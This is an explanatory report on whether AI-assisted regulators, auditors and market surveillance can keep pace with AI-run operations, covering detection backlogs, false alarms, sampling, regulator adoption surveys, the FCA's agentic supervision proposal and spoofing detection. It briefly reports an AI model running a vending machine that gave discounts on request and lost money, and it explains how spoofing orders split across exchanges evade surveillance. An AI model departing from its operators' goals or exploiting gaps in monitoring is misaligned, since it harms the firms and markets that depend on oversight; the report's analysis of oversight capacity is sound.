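# Whether AI-assisted oversight and auditing scale as fast as AI-run operations

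## What would it mean for oversight to keep pace with AI-run operations?

Regulators, tax authorities, auditors and stock exchanges check whether organisations obey the law and report honestly. For most of their history, they worked at roughly the same speed as the organisations they checked, because clerks, traders and accountants did the work and inspectors read their records. Organisations now hand much of that work to software, including artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the bodies that check them have begun to use AI too. Whether the checking can grow as fast as the work depends on how much of the activity these bodies examine, how long breaches go unnoticed and how many cases people can resolve.

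An AI-run operation is an activity in which AI systems make most of the routine decisions, while people set the goals or handle exceptions. A company may have several AI-run operations alongside departments that people run. An overseer is any body that checks an organisation from outside: a regulator, a tax authority, an auditor, the surveillance unit of an exchange or an independent evaluator. A firm's own compliance department does not count as an overseer here, although overseers often depend on its records.

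Nobody has yet documented a large organisation run entirely by AI, though there have been small trials. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes one in which the AI company Anthropic told its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit, choosing the stock and setting the prices. In its first month the system sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A later version did much better at Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's. One person could audit a vending machine, so the evidence about oversight at scale comes from heavily automated activities such as securities trading, payments and tax filing. Applying that evidence to a fully AI-run firm is an inference. It assumes that volume and speed will strain overseers in the same way, and it leaves out whatever is new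 about software that plans and adapts.

### The oversight pipeline

The oversight pipeline is the series of stages in an overseer's work. The overseer first obtains data, through compulsory filings or by asking for it. In detection, the overseer picks out the records that may show a breach, and in triage decides which of them deserve staff time. In investigation, the overseer establishes what happened, usually with further documents and a reply from the suspected party. If the investigator finds something wrong, the last stage is sanction or correction, which closes the case with a fine, a repayment or an amended return.

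Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, checks claims through a process that includes most of these stages. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, reviews about 37,500 claims a year, and its *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes the procedure. CMS draws a random sample within each type of claim and asks the doctor, hospital or supplier for the medical records. If no records arrive within 75 days (60 from the 2026 report onwards), the claim counts as an error. Nurses, doctors and certified coders review the records that arrive. The contractors that pay Medicare claims then recover overpayments and reimburse underpayments, and providers and patients may appeal.

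Better software could read the records faster and might well read them more consistently, but it would still have to wait for a hospital to send them, and the right of appeal would remain. The process is slow even without disputes. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* reports that the error rate for fiscal year 2025 is based on claims from July 2023 to June 2024.

### Measures of pace

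Coverage is the share of activity checked to a stated depth. For example, a computer that compares every tax return with employers' wage reports covers 100% of returns at a shallow depth, while inspectors who examine the books behind one return in 200 cover 0.5% at a greater depth. Detection lag is the time between a breach and when the overseer first recognizes it. Yield is what a check recovers or corrects, per case or per unit of cost. Response capacity is the number of flagged cases the overseer can investigate and resolve in a given time.

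These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose an exchange's surveillance unit replaces a weekly reading of 2% of orders with automated screening of all of them. Coverage rises to 100%, though only at the depth of the screen, and detection lag falls from days to minutes. But the screen raises 500 alerts a day and staff can still resolve only 100, so the backlog grows by 400 a day. Yield per alert probably falls too, because the screen flags many marginal orders that a human reader would have passed over. A report that gave only the fiftyfold gain in coverage would be accurate but would omit the growing backlog.

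Oversight can fall behind even when detection stays accurate, if there are too few people to review the alerts. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments, with software that scores payments for risk and a team of six analysts who work through the alerts. When the simulated fraud rose to five times its reported rate and the team stayed at six, one alerting policy produced 1,405 alerts a day against a cap of 900, and 56% of its alerts expired. The scoring model still separated fraudulent from honest payments almost perfectly. At the reported fraud rate, losses were 12% and 21% of the victims' money under two of the policies. At five times that rate, they ranged from 37% to 59% across all the policies. The simulation did not test whether a larger team would have restored the earlier results.

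Detection lag can also be misleading, because an overseer can calculate it only for breaches that somebody eventually found. If a new system finds easy breaches quickly and misses hard ones, the average lag gets shorter.

### The oversight gap

Whether oversight keeps pace depends on how much checking an operation needs as well as how much it gets, and both may change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates three quantities for when AI companies use AI to do their own research and development. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools available to provide it. Oversight achieved is how much takes place. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

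Their definitions concern AI research, where a company's own staff do much of the oversight, but they apply to an outside overseer with little adjustment. Suppose a regulator should examine 1,000 cases a month and has the people and software to examine 600, but examines only 400 because management has moved some staff to a different project. The gap is the 600 cases that it should examine but doesn't. Buying software that raises capacity to 800 won't narrow the gap until someone does the extra work. Chan and colleagues make the same point about companies that could oversee their systems but don't because of cost or neglect. On this account, an overseer keeps pace if the gap does not widen as the operation grows.

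Automation can both narrow and widen the oversight gap. AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and companies can monitor them continuously in ways employees would find intolerable. Automation can also free people for review, and more capable systems may make fewer errors, which would reduce the need for oversight. But automated workers make more decisions per hour, some of them harder for people to understand, and a company with fewer staff has fewer people who know the system well enough to notice a fault. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects are stronger. They propose that companies collect data, including the share of AI-generated outputs that turn out to have defects and the time until someone discovers each defect, broken down by severity and by how much review the output received. Of the metrics they list, time to discovery comes closest to measuring detection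 lag.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), are more definite. Their economic model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, with the cost of verifying the result, which stays high because it depends on human time and experience. The gap leaves some tasks cheap to automate but too expensive to check. For those tasks, a firm gains by deploying unverified systems, since it keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk. The economists distrust AI verification as a solution because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

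This conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that verification remains limited by human time. That is true of only part of a regulator's work. Matching two databases takes almost no human time, but hearing a company's defence takes a good deal. The share of a case that needs human time matters more than how good the AI is.

### What happens when only part of a case speeds up

The arithmetic is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* is, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *f*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design and finds that a tool that does one-fifth of the work 20 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.235, and that an infinitely fast tool would reach only 1.25.

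In a hypothetical enforcement case that takes 100 staff hours, AI speeds up 40 of those hours tenfold, cutting them to 4, while interviews, legal review and negotiation still take the other 60. The case now takes 64 hours, so the same staff can close 1.56 times as many. With perfect, instantaneous AI, they could close 1.67 times as many. If the activity under oversight doubles every year, after three years it is eight times as large, and coverage has fallen to about 20% of its starting level. The table repeats the calculation for cases with more automatable hours, keeping the tenfold speed-up. All its numbers are illustrative.

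| Automatable hours out of 100 | Rise in cases closed | Ceiling with infinitely fast AI | Coverage after three years (start = 100%) | Coverage after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.56 times | 1.67 times | 20% | 10% |
| 90 | 5.26 times | 10 times | 66% | 33% |
| 97 | 7.87 times | 33 times | 98% | 49% |

With 90 automatable hours out of 100, the overseer does far better but still falls behind. Holding coverage steady for three years takes about 97 automatable hours, and even that is not enough by the fourth year. A fixed speed-up happens only once while the growth continues, so the 1.56-fold gain offsets less than eight months of annual doubling, and the 5.26-fold gain about two years and five months. After that, the overseer needs a further improvement, more staff or a different way of choosing cases.

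Two things could improve this outlook. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to human work with AI assistance, but it also discusses Gustafson's law, under which people use extra machine power to do more routine tasks in the same time instead of finishing a fixed task sooner. An overseer could likewise use more computing power to run fully automated checks on more cases, though only to the depth such checks can reach. The split between 40 and 60 hours could also change. In the economic model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), better AI brings diminishing gains while a firm applies it to a fixed set of steps, until some improvement makes it worthwhile to reorganise the work. A tax authority could similarly redesign its cases around what software does well, but it has less freedom than a firm because statute often fixes who must decide and who must be heard.

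*Between Spark and Silicon* notes that real work is also not a single sequence of steps. This changes little about throughput at an understaffed agency, since staff can spend any hour saved on another case. But it does affect how long each case takes. If an analysis is finished a week earlier but then waits a week longer for a mandatory legal review, the case ends on the same day as before.

Delay depends on how close the team is to its limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a workplace where tasks arrive at random and compete for human attention. In its formula, the average wait is the product of three terms: the average time a task takes, a term that grows with the variability of those times, and ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. The last term equals 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy. Once work arrives as fast as people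 can clear it, waits grow without bound.

AI can bring an overloaded team back from that point if two conditions hold. It must handle a large enough share of the tasks, and people must spend less time, on average, checking its output and repairing the errors they miss than they would spend doing the task by hand. The second condition is easy to fail. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a case takes 10 hours by hand and an AI draft takes 3 hours to check, but one draft in five contains an error that reviewers miss and that later takes 40 hours to fix. The average AI-assisted case then takes 3 + 8 = 11 hours, and a queue that was already too long gets longer. Even when AI lowers the average time per case, occasional very long repairs make those times more variable, which can lengthen waits even though the typical case gets faster.

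Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that a rational reviewer responds to congestion by letting more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread and spending less time on those they still read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, "oversight saturation", in which repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, possibly long before anything visibly goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews decades of research on automation and argues that extended use erodes the overseer's critical thinking as well as attention. The queueing result is theoretical, and the automation research comes from kinds of work other than a regulator's, so the size of the effect in a supervisory agency is unknown. Still, these findings give a reason to doubt case counts, because a team under pressure can keep its numbers up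 by reviewing less carefully.

### Why good detectors produce mostly false alarms

Detection itself creates much of the work for the later stages. Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. It catches 95% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false positives, so under 9% of the 10,940 alerts are right. These numbers are illustrative, but the proportion of illicit transactions is realistic for some work. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that about one transaction in a thousand is laundering and that each alert takes an analyst an hour to review. At that rate, the 10,940 alerts would occupy one analyst for more than six years.

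Reducing false positives would make the detector's alerts much more reliable, while raising its detection rate would barely help. If it caught 99% of the illicit transactions, 9% of its alerts would be right. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, almost half would be right, and for nine in ten to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one lawful transaction in 9,500. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about break-ins to computer networks. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected that security staff would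 no longer respond to them, though he did not test this.

Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false positives, but *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that beyond a certain point, detection of true cases also falls quickly. An overseer therefore has to weigh investigating innocent people against missing guilty ones, and the choice gets harder when volume grows but staff numbers do not.

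Still, 9% is much better than random selection would achieve. If investigators picked 10,940 of the million transactions at random, they would find about 11 illicit ones, whereas the detector's 10,940 alerts include 950. This makes it very useful to an overseer that has spare staff and can clear innocent people discreetly and at low cost. It works less well when each alert freezes an account or opens a formal inquiry, or when there are more alerts than staff can read. Ranking the alerts helps with the backlog because analysts can start with the highest scores, though the alerts they don't reach go unread.

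### Must oversight grow as fast as the activity?

For many purposes, an overseer does not have to check a constant share of activity, and in those cases the falling coverage in the bottleneck example is not alarming. To estimate an error rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, an overseer needs a random sample of about 1,070 transactions. That figure assumes the least favourable case, an error rate near 50%. It is nearly the same for a hundred thousand transactions as for a hundred billion, so the sample can stay the same size if activity grows eightfold.

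In US public finance, the sample an agency uses to estimate improper payments need not grow with its spending, because the federal budget office's 2021 guidance, *M-21-19*, treats an estimate as statistically valid if it comes with a point estimate and a confidence interval. CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* shows that the Medicare spending covered by these estimates rose from $358 billion in the 2015 report to $440 billion in the 2025 report, while the 95% interval around the error rate was 1.3 percentage points wide both times. The 2025 estimate was 6.55%, or $28.83 billion.

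A national average gives little guidance on where to send inspectors. The 2025 rate ranged from 3.15% for hospital inpatient claims to 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. Finding such differences takes a larger sample, because each category needs enough cases of its own. CMS explains that from 1996 to 2002 the programme sampled about 6,000 claims and could report only a national figure. CMS also stresses that the rate is not a fraud rate. It counts payments that broke Medicare's rules, often because paperwork was missing, and would miss a fraudulent claim backed by convincing forged records. Sampling also corrects only the errors in the sampled claims, so billions in other improper payments remain uncorrected until someone investigates.

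Deterrence is another way to do more with few checks. If the people behind an operation weigh only expected costs, a breach is unprofitable when the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. With a 5% chance of detection, a penalty above $20 million would deter a $1 million breach, even if the overseer never looks at the other 95%. But the penalty must rise as coverage falls. If the chance of detection drops to a fifth of its starting level, as coverage did in the example with 40 automatable hours, the penalty must exceed $100 million. Legal caps or a company's limited assets may rule that out. Deterrence also works only if someone the penalty would hurt knows about the breach and can prevent it. In an AI-run operation, the owners would have to prevent breaches through the goals and limits they give the system, and the vending-machine trials give little reason to be confident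 that the system would follow them.

Both shortcuts work badly against breaches that are rare and very large. Suppose one transaction in 100,000 conceals a ruinous fraud. A random sample of 1,070 has about a 1% chance of containing even one. For a sample with no errors, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets the upper limit on the true error rate at the value that would produce such a clean sample only 5% of the time. By this rule, ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 clean cases, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. At an hour per case, checking 300,000 would keep more than 170 people busy for a year. Software could check faster, but if it recognises only half of the breaches it reads, the requirement doubles to 600,000. These figures assume that errors occur independently. Decisions by a single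 AI model may well violate that assumption, since one flaw can repeat across thousands of transactions and an update can introduce a new flaw overnight.

The tolerable rate also falls as the possible damage rises. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to safety tests of AI models. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs at least 915 trials if the harm occurs once in 100 uses. If it occurs once in 10,000 uses, the regulator needs at least 92,097 trials, which is beyond existing practice, according to the paper.

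An overseer can improve on random sampling by checking every very large transaction and only a few small ones. This works as long as a large fraud appears in the records as a large transaction. If the fraud is split into thousands of ordinary-looking payments, the overseer has to go back to screening everything for suspicious patterns, which produces false positives and a queue of flagged cases to review.

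## How far behind the firms they supervise are regulators in using AI?

Financial regulators report using AI much less than the firms they supervise. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 40% of firms but only 20% of regulators had reached an advanced stage of adoption. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre, a research group at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to such firms, and 130 central banks and other financial authorities.

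Respondents placed their own organisation at one of five stages: very limited use, exploring, piloting, scaling or transforming. The centre calls the last two advanced. The table shows the share of organisations at or beyond each stage, calculated from the number at each stage. By these counts, 25 of the 130 regulators, or 19%, are advanced. The published 20% comes from adding two rounded figures.

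| Stage reached | Firms | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring or beyond | 97% | 92% |
| Piloting or beyond | 82% | 52% |
| Scaling or transforming | 40% | 19% |
| Transforming | 14% | 2% |

Nearly all firms and regulators are at least looking at AI. Regulators are well behind firms in trying it out and proportionally further behind in using it widely. The ratio is largest at the last stage, about nine to one, but that figure is based on only two regulators.

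Nobody checked these self-assessments, and a bank and a central bank may mean different things by "scaling". The sample was also not random, since the centre distributed the questionnaire through partner organisations, direct outreach and LinkedIn. The centre warns that institutions more interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Only two of the 130 authorities operate in North America, so the results provide little evidence about US overseers such as FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, which has used machine learning for years.

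The survey also covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the gap is widening. Its closest measure of the lag in years is a comparison with the centre's 2020 study, which found that 76.6% of fintechs (technology-based financial firms) were piloting AI or further along. About five years later, 52% of regulators were at that stage. The questions in the two studies were not identical, so the comparison only roughly indicates that regulators trail fintechs by five years or more.

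### Which firms and which regulators

Fintechs account for much of the gap. They make up 58% of the firms in the sample, and 47% of them report advanced adoption, compared with 30% of traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Regulators trail traditional institutions by about 11 percentage points and the full sample of firms by 21. The sample leans towards smaller institutions, and the centre cautions that its averages may hide differences at the largest ones. The gap between regulators and the biggest banks, whose failures would do the most damage, could therefore be quite different.

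National income matters at least as much. In advanced economies, 51% of firms and 33% of regulators report advanced adoption, compared with 32% and 10% in emerging and developing economies. Regulators in advanced economies are therefore about as likely to report it as firms in emerging and developing ones. Firms are about 1.5 times as likely as regulators to report it in advanced economies, and about three times as likely in emerging and developing ones. The threefold gap is imprecise because the 10% is only eight authorities out of 79.

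The centre also asked about agentic AI, meaning systems that choose their own series of actions to pursue a goal. This is the technology closest to an AI-run operation. The centre found that 52% of firms and 28% of regulators were at the pilot stage or beyond, though fewer than half of those firms had got past a pilot. It concludes that regulators must adopt agentic AI to match the systems they oversee.

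Adoption rates alone don't measure the gap between firms' use of AI and regulators' ability to oversee it. The most common uses among firms are internal, led by process automation (79% at the pilot stage or beyond), data visualisation (75%) and software engineering (75%). A bank that writes its code with AI does not necessarily give its regulator more transactions to check. Fraud detection (57%) and credit-risk modelling (54%) matter more to a supervisor because they affect which payments a bank blocks and who gets a loan.

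### What regulators use AI for

Market surveillance, the search for manipulation and other misconduct in trading, is regulators' most common use of AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that of the 74 authorities for which the task is relevant, 23 (31%) are piloting or deploying AI for it, and only seven (9%) have fully deployed a system. Another ten expect to deploy one within three years. Even if they all do and every pilot succeeds, fewer than half of the 74 will have a system deployed.

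Among regulators, 27% are piloting or deploying AI to supervise banks' defences against money laundering, and 24% are doing so for inspections. The share is lower for later stages of oversight, with 16% using AI to collect evidence, mostly in pilots. An authority that automates surveillance first may just move the backlog from the people who look for suspicious trades to the people who must prove that a trade broke the law.

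### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give figures from 2% to 85% for regulators' use of technology, mostly because they count different things. The broadest category is supervisory technology (suptech), meaning software, including AI, that regulators use to supervise firms. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) reports that 85% of financial authorities in advanced economies used suptech. That figure comes from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, and CGAP, a think tank housed at the World Bank, also cites it in a July 2026 brief on how far emerging economies lag behind. S&P Global's *Closing the gap* cites the same 2025 report's finding that only 2% of supervisory authorities had widespread generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and compares this with 30% of financial institutions.

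The effect of definitions is clearest when different ones are applied to the same authorities. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2024 edition of the suptech survey, which covered 112 authorities in 97 countries. Of the 76 that answered an optional question about AI, 41% had some AI project if initial exploration counts, but only five (6.6%) had deployed an AI tool.

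| What counts | Share of authorities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI in the organisation, including exploration | 92% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Any suptech, with or without AI (advanced economies only) | 85% | Starling Insights |
| AI for supervision, including exploration | 41% | Gambacorta and colleagues |
| AI scaling or transforming across the organisation | 19% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
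| AI for market surveillance in full deployment | 9% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| AI for supervision in deployment | 6.6% | Gambacorta and colleagues |
| Widespread generative AI | 2% | S&P Global |

The 92% and 41% figures both include exploration, but the 92% covers whole organisations and comes from a survey at least a year later. Scope affects the 19% too, because an authority whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot could describe itself as scaling AI without using any to supervise banks. According to a World Bank summary in the Cambridge report, this is roughly the position in many emerging economies, where basic generative tools are widespread among staff but few authorities use AI for core supervisory tasks. The deployment figures, all below 10%, are a better guide to how much authorities use AI in oversight.

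Gambacorta and colleagues cite a rise in the number of authorities with live suptech from 54 in 2022 to 171 in 2024, but some of that growth may come from wider participation in the survey. Only 139 authorities took part in 2024, according to Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter 16*, so the 171 must include answers from earlier years.

### Why regulators lag

The best-supported causes of regulators' lag are a shortage of skills and old data systems. There is some evidence that limited budgets also contribute, mainly in poorer countries. The other usual explanations (procurement rules, the need to justify public decisions and weak competitive pressure) rest mostly on inference.

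In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators named a lack of AI training as an obstacle to adoption, compared with 17% of firms, the widest gap between the two groups on any obstacle. Both groups have trouble recruiting AI specialists, with 47% of regulators and 41% of firms naming it as an obstacle. The answers do not show whether this is due to low pay, slow hiring or a general shortage of candidates, though pay is the obvious explanation for regulators, since a bank can outbid a public agency for an engineer. The gap in training suggests that regulators could gain a good deal by teaching their existing staff, provided they can keep them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, has lost AI staff.

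Old systems also hold regulators back. Technology and infrastructure were an obstacle for 45% of regulators, compared with 28% of firms, and 46% of regulators use no cloud computing. According to the World Bank summary, some authorities in emerging economies hold data that is fragmented or in formats AI tools can't readily use, and several have decided to fix their basic systems first.

Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities using a public cloud were 47 percentage points more likely to have at least one AI project than those with no cloud. However, only 45 authorities supplied the information, five of them with a public cloud, and the result is only weakly significant. Wanting to use AI could also be what leads some authorities to move to the cloud. Others avoid the cloud because they worry about the security of confidential data.

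Regulators cite a lack of money less often than one might expect. In emerging economies, 38% of authorities said insufficient funding limits their monitoring of AI in the financial sector, compared with 20% in advanced economies. Funding is not among the six most common obstacles to regulators' own adoption of AI, the sixth of which 18% of them named. Training and recruitment cost money, though, so answers that cite them may partly reflect tight budgets. Just over half of the firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, which suggests the software need not be expensive, although a small fintech needs less than a national regulator does.

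Public authorities also have to justify their decisions in ways that firms often don't. An applicant who is refused a licence will want reasons, and a model that can't supply them is of limited use, however accurate it is. The adoption figures fit this account: 31% of authorities use or pilot AI in market surveillance, where staff can examine an alert before acting on it, but only 9% do so for approving products or services. The Cambridge Centre explains the low use in licensing differently, suggesting that the criteria are largely qualitative and give a model little to learn from. The legal and regulatory environment was an obstacle for 35% of regulators and 23% of firms, but that category could cover anything from privacy law to purchasing rules.

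The evidence on procurement is weaker. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that specialised banking supervisors may face looser purchasing rules than supervisors attached to government ministries, which could help them start advanced projects, but they did not test this. In a small sample of 36 authorities, they found that those relying entirely on outside suppliers were 62 percentage points less likely to have any AI project than those that build their own tools. They attribute this gap to the opacity of commercial products, which faster purchasing would not fix.

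Weak competition could plausibly explain why regulators lag, since a fintech that ignores AI may lose customers and a regulator has no customers to lose. But the Cambridge Centre presents this as a likely explanation, not a survey finding, and its own figures are some evidence against it. Traditional banks and insurers also have competitors, yet their rate of advanced adoption is closer to the regulators' than to the fintechs'. Old systems and internal complexity seem to slow large organisations whether or not they have competitors.

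Authorities may be able to reduce some of the lag themselves. Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities with a dedicated suptech unit had on average 6.5 more suptech tools in deployment, in a sample where the average authority had about seven. Those with all three institution-wide strategies, for data, digital transformation and suptech, used about 20 more tools than others, but having any one of the strategies alone was associated with fewer deployed tools. These are correlations, and causation could run the other way, since an authority with many tools has a reason to set up a unit to manage them.

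### When it makes sense to go slowly

Slow adoption can be sensible because a regulator that wrongly accuses a firm may ruin it, while a bank that wrongly blocks a card can unblock it. The World Bank summary warns that overreliance on AI could make supervision much less effective and damage a regulator's reputation. How much firms have gained by moving faster is also unclear. In the Cambridge survey, 40% reported higher profits from AI and 43% reported no change. Some of their speed may come from skipping checks, since 65% of the firms that answered do not monitor their models for bias. A regulator that waits can learn from firms' mistakes and buy tools that others have tested.

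This is a good reason to keep AI out of decisions on licences and penalties, but not to delay the preparation. According to the World Bank summary, the authorities with more advanced uses had generally been experimenting for six to eight years, beginning well before generative AI became mainstream. A regulator that starts late may lack that experience even if it can buy the same software.

Only 24% of regulators gather data on how much AI the industry uses, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. Just 5% track whether AI is causing markets to move together, a danger if many firms rely on similar models. Regulators probably lack staff who know what to ask and have time to read the answers. Caution about using AI doesn't explain the lack of data, because a regulator can send out a questionnaire without any AI of its own.

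### The agentic supervisory model

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, has received a detailed proposal for catching up with the firms it supervises. Its Board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, July 2026), makes seven priority recommendations, the sixth of which is that the FCA consider building an "agentic supervisory model".

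Supervision often works by correspondence. A firm interprets its obligations, assembles evidence and submits a return, and supervisors then read it and ask further questions. Mills proposes that AI agents sort these submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for more information and keep a log of open issues. Eventually the FCA's agents might exchange routine questions and answers directly with firms' agents. These changes would speed up some investigation as well as detection.

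Other tools would cover the whole market. They would analyse trades and order books for signs of abuse, pool complaints and prices from many firms, and search for risks from firms' reliance on the same AI model or data supplier. Mills argues that a fault in a widely used model may produce a signal at each firm that is too weak to prompt action.

Pooling complaints across firms can reveal a problem too small for any one firm to detect. Suppose 40 insurers each receive about 100 complaints a month, with random variation of about 10 either way. An update to a model they all use raises complaints by 8%. Each insurer now sees about 108, which is within its normal range. The regulator sees about 4,320 in total instead of the expected 4,000. Random variation in the total is only about 63, so the increase is about five times the usual fluctuation. This assumes that complaints vary independently across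 firms; a news story that prompts customers everywhere to complain would make the total noisier. The regulator can do this calculation without AI if all 40 insurers promptly report comparable figures.

Data is therefore the main practical requirement. Firms would have to supply timely, structured information on outcomes, moving from periodic returns towards a continuous flow. Mills also calls for ways to establish each agent's identity and permissions, protocols for audit and for escalating problems to people, and a close study of whether the data must be machine-readable throughout. He expects larger firms to manage this sooner and suggests simpler interfaces or longer transitions for small ones. The FCA would also need suitable models, and regulators cannot assume they will have access to the most advanced ones.

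Mills limits the agents' authority with a five-level scale based on the human role. A person may be an operator who uses AI as a tool, a collaborator who works alongside it, a consultant who makes a decision after the AI has compared the options, an approver who authorises actions it has prepared, or an observer who watches it act within set limits. He recommends that the FCA go no further than the approver level. Supervisors would remain responsible for judgement, dealings with firms beyond the routine exchanges between agents, and every decision to intervene or take enforcement action.

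This safeguard also limits how much the agents add to response capacity, since supervisors still have to consider every action they prepare. Mills acknowledges that success depends less on the technology than on how supervisors sort and act on what it finds. He also warns that closer monitoring could discourage innovation unless the FCA sets sensible thresholds for what deserves attention. The law firm Slaughter and May suggests in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* that the most pressing issue may be whether supervisory capacity can keep pace.

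In the FCA's initial response, its chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and said the recommendations build on work already under way, including the regulator's own use of AI, but he did not accept any specific recommendation. The decisions rest with the Board and executive. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by another law firm, lists two next steps, neither of which would create the supervisory agents: a review within three to six months of which activities fall under FCA regulation, and a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026.

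Some regulators elsewhere have begun using agents, as the 28% in the Cambridge survey indicates. The World Bank summary describes authorities in emerging economies that are cautiously working on agents, chatbots and similar tools to search internal knowledge, analyse complaints and assess supervisory documents for risk and compliance. These accounts do not report how many breaches the tools caught or how much staff time they saved. The authorities themselves may struggle to produce such figures, since 63% of the regulators in the survey said they have difficulty measuring the value of their AI.

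## Has market surveillance kept up with automated trading?

Market surveillance is regulators' most common use of AI, and because traders automated early, it offers one of the longest records of overseers trying to keep up with machines. The vast majority of transactions in US securities markets now happen electronically, at high speed and across many venues, according to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the markets' regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

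Automated trading closely resembles a large-scale AI-run operation because software makes the routine decisions about individual orders, although people still design the strategies and answer for them. In the United States, the collection and screening of records have roughly kept up with the growth in trading, but exchanges and brokers have fought in court over the cost. Much less is known about what happens after an alert, and a case in India suggests that this stage takes up most of the time.

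### How order records become alerts

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Traders and their software use it to predict the price, since many waiting buyers suggest that it will rise. Spoofers exploit this by placing orders they intend to cancel, so that others see demand or supply that does not exist.

Suppose buyers are offering $10.00 for a share and a trader wants to sell 2,000 shares for more than that. She places an order to sell at $10.04, then a much larger set of orders to buy at slightly lower prices. Other traders' software detects the apparent demand and raises its bids. Her shares sell at $10.04, and she cancels the buy orders a tenth of a second later.

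| Time after 10:00:00 | Event | Appears in a record of executed trades? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 seconds | Order to sell 2,000 shares at $10.04 | No |
| 0.2 seconds | Five orders to buy 50,000 shares in total, at $9.98 to $10.00 | No |
| 0.9 seconds | Sale of 2,000 shares at $10.04 | Yes |
| 1.0 seconds | Cancellation of all five buy orders | No |

An investigator who has only the executed trades sees one ordinary sale at the market price. The trick adds just $80 in profit, but a program that repeats it 500 times a day earns an extra $40,000.

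Surveillance software needs the full sequence of messages to catch the pattern. It groups the messages by order, reconstructs the order book at each moment, and searches for combinations that match a known kind of abuse. A simple rule might flag any trader who sells shares and, within a second, cancels buy orders at least ten times as large. The software could then rank the alerts by how often the trader did this and how far the price moved each time. An analyst reads the highest-ranked alerts, discards those with an innocent explanation, and opens an inquiry into the rest.

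Many alerts have an innocent explanation. Market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, cancel orders whenever the price moves because they could lose money on orders left at the old price. A single round of these cancellations can look exactly like the example above. Repetition helps investigators tell the two apart, especially if the cancelled orders are always on the side that benefits the trader's real order. Even then, investigators have to show that the trader meant to cancel from the start, which is even harder if an algorithm learned the tactic without being programmed to.

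The trader could also place the large orders on one exchange and the small one on another, using two brokers. Each exchange would then record only half of the sequence, and neither half would look suspicious on its own. A regulator can catch this only with a record that covers every exchange and identifies the same customer at both brokers.

### Fourteen years to build one audit trail

For decades, brokers answered regulators' questions about trades on paper questionnaires, called blue sheets after their colour. When volumes rose in the late 1980s, the SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper with an electronic system in which brokers still reply to regulators' requests. Regulators still use this system, but it records only executed trades, not how brokers routed, changed or cancelled orders, so it would miss three of the four rows in the table.

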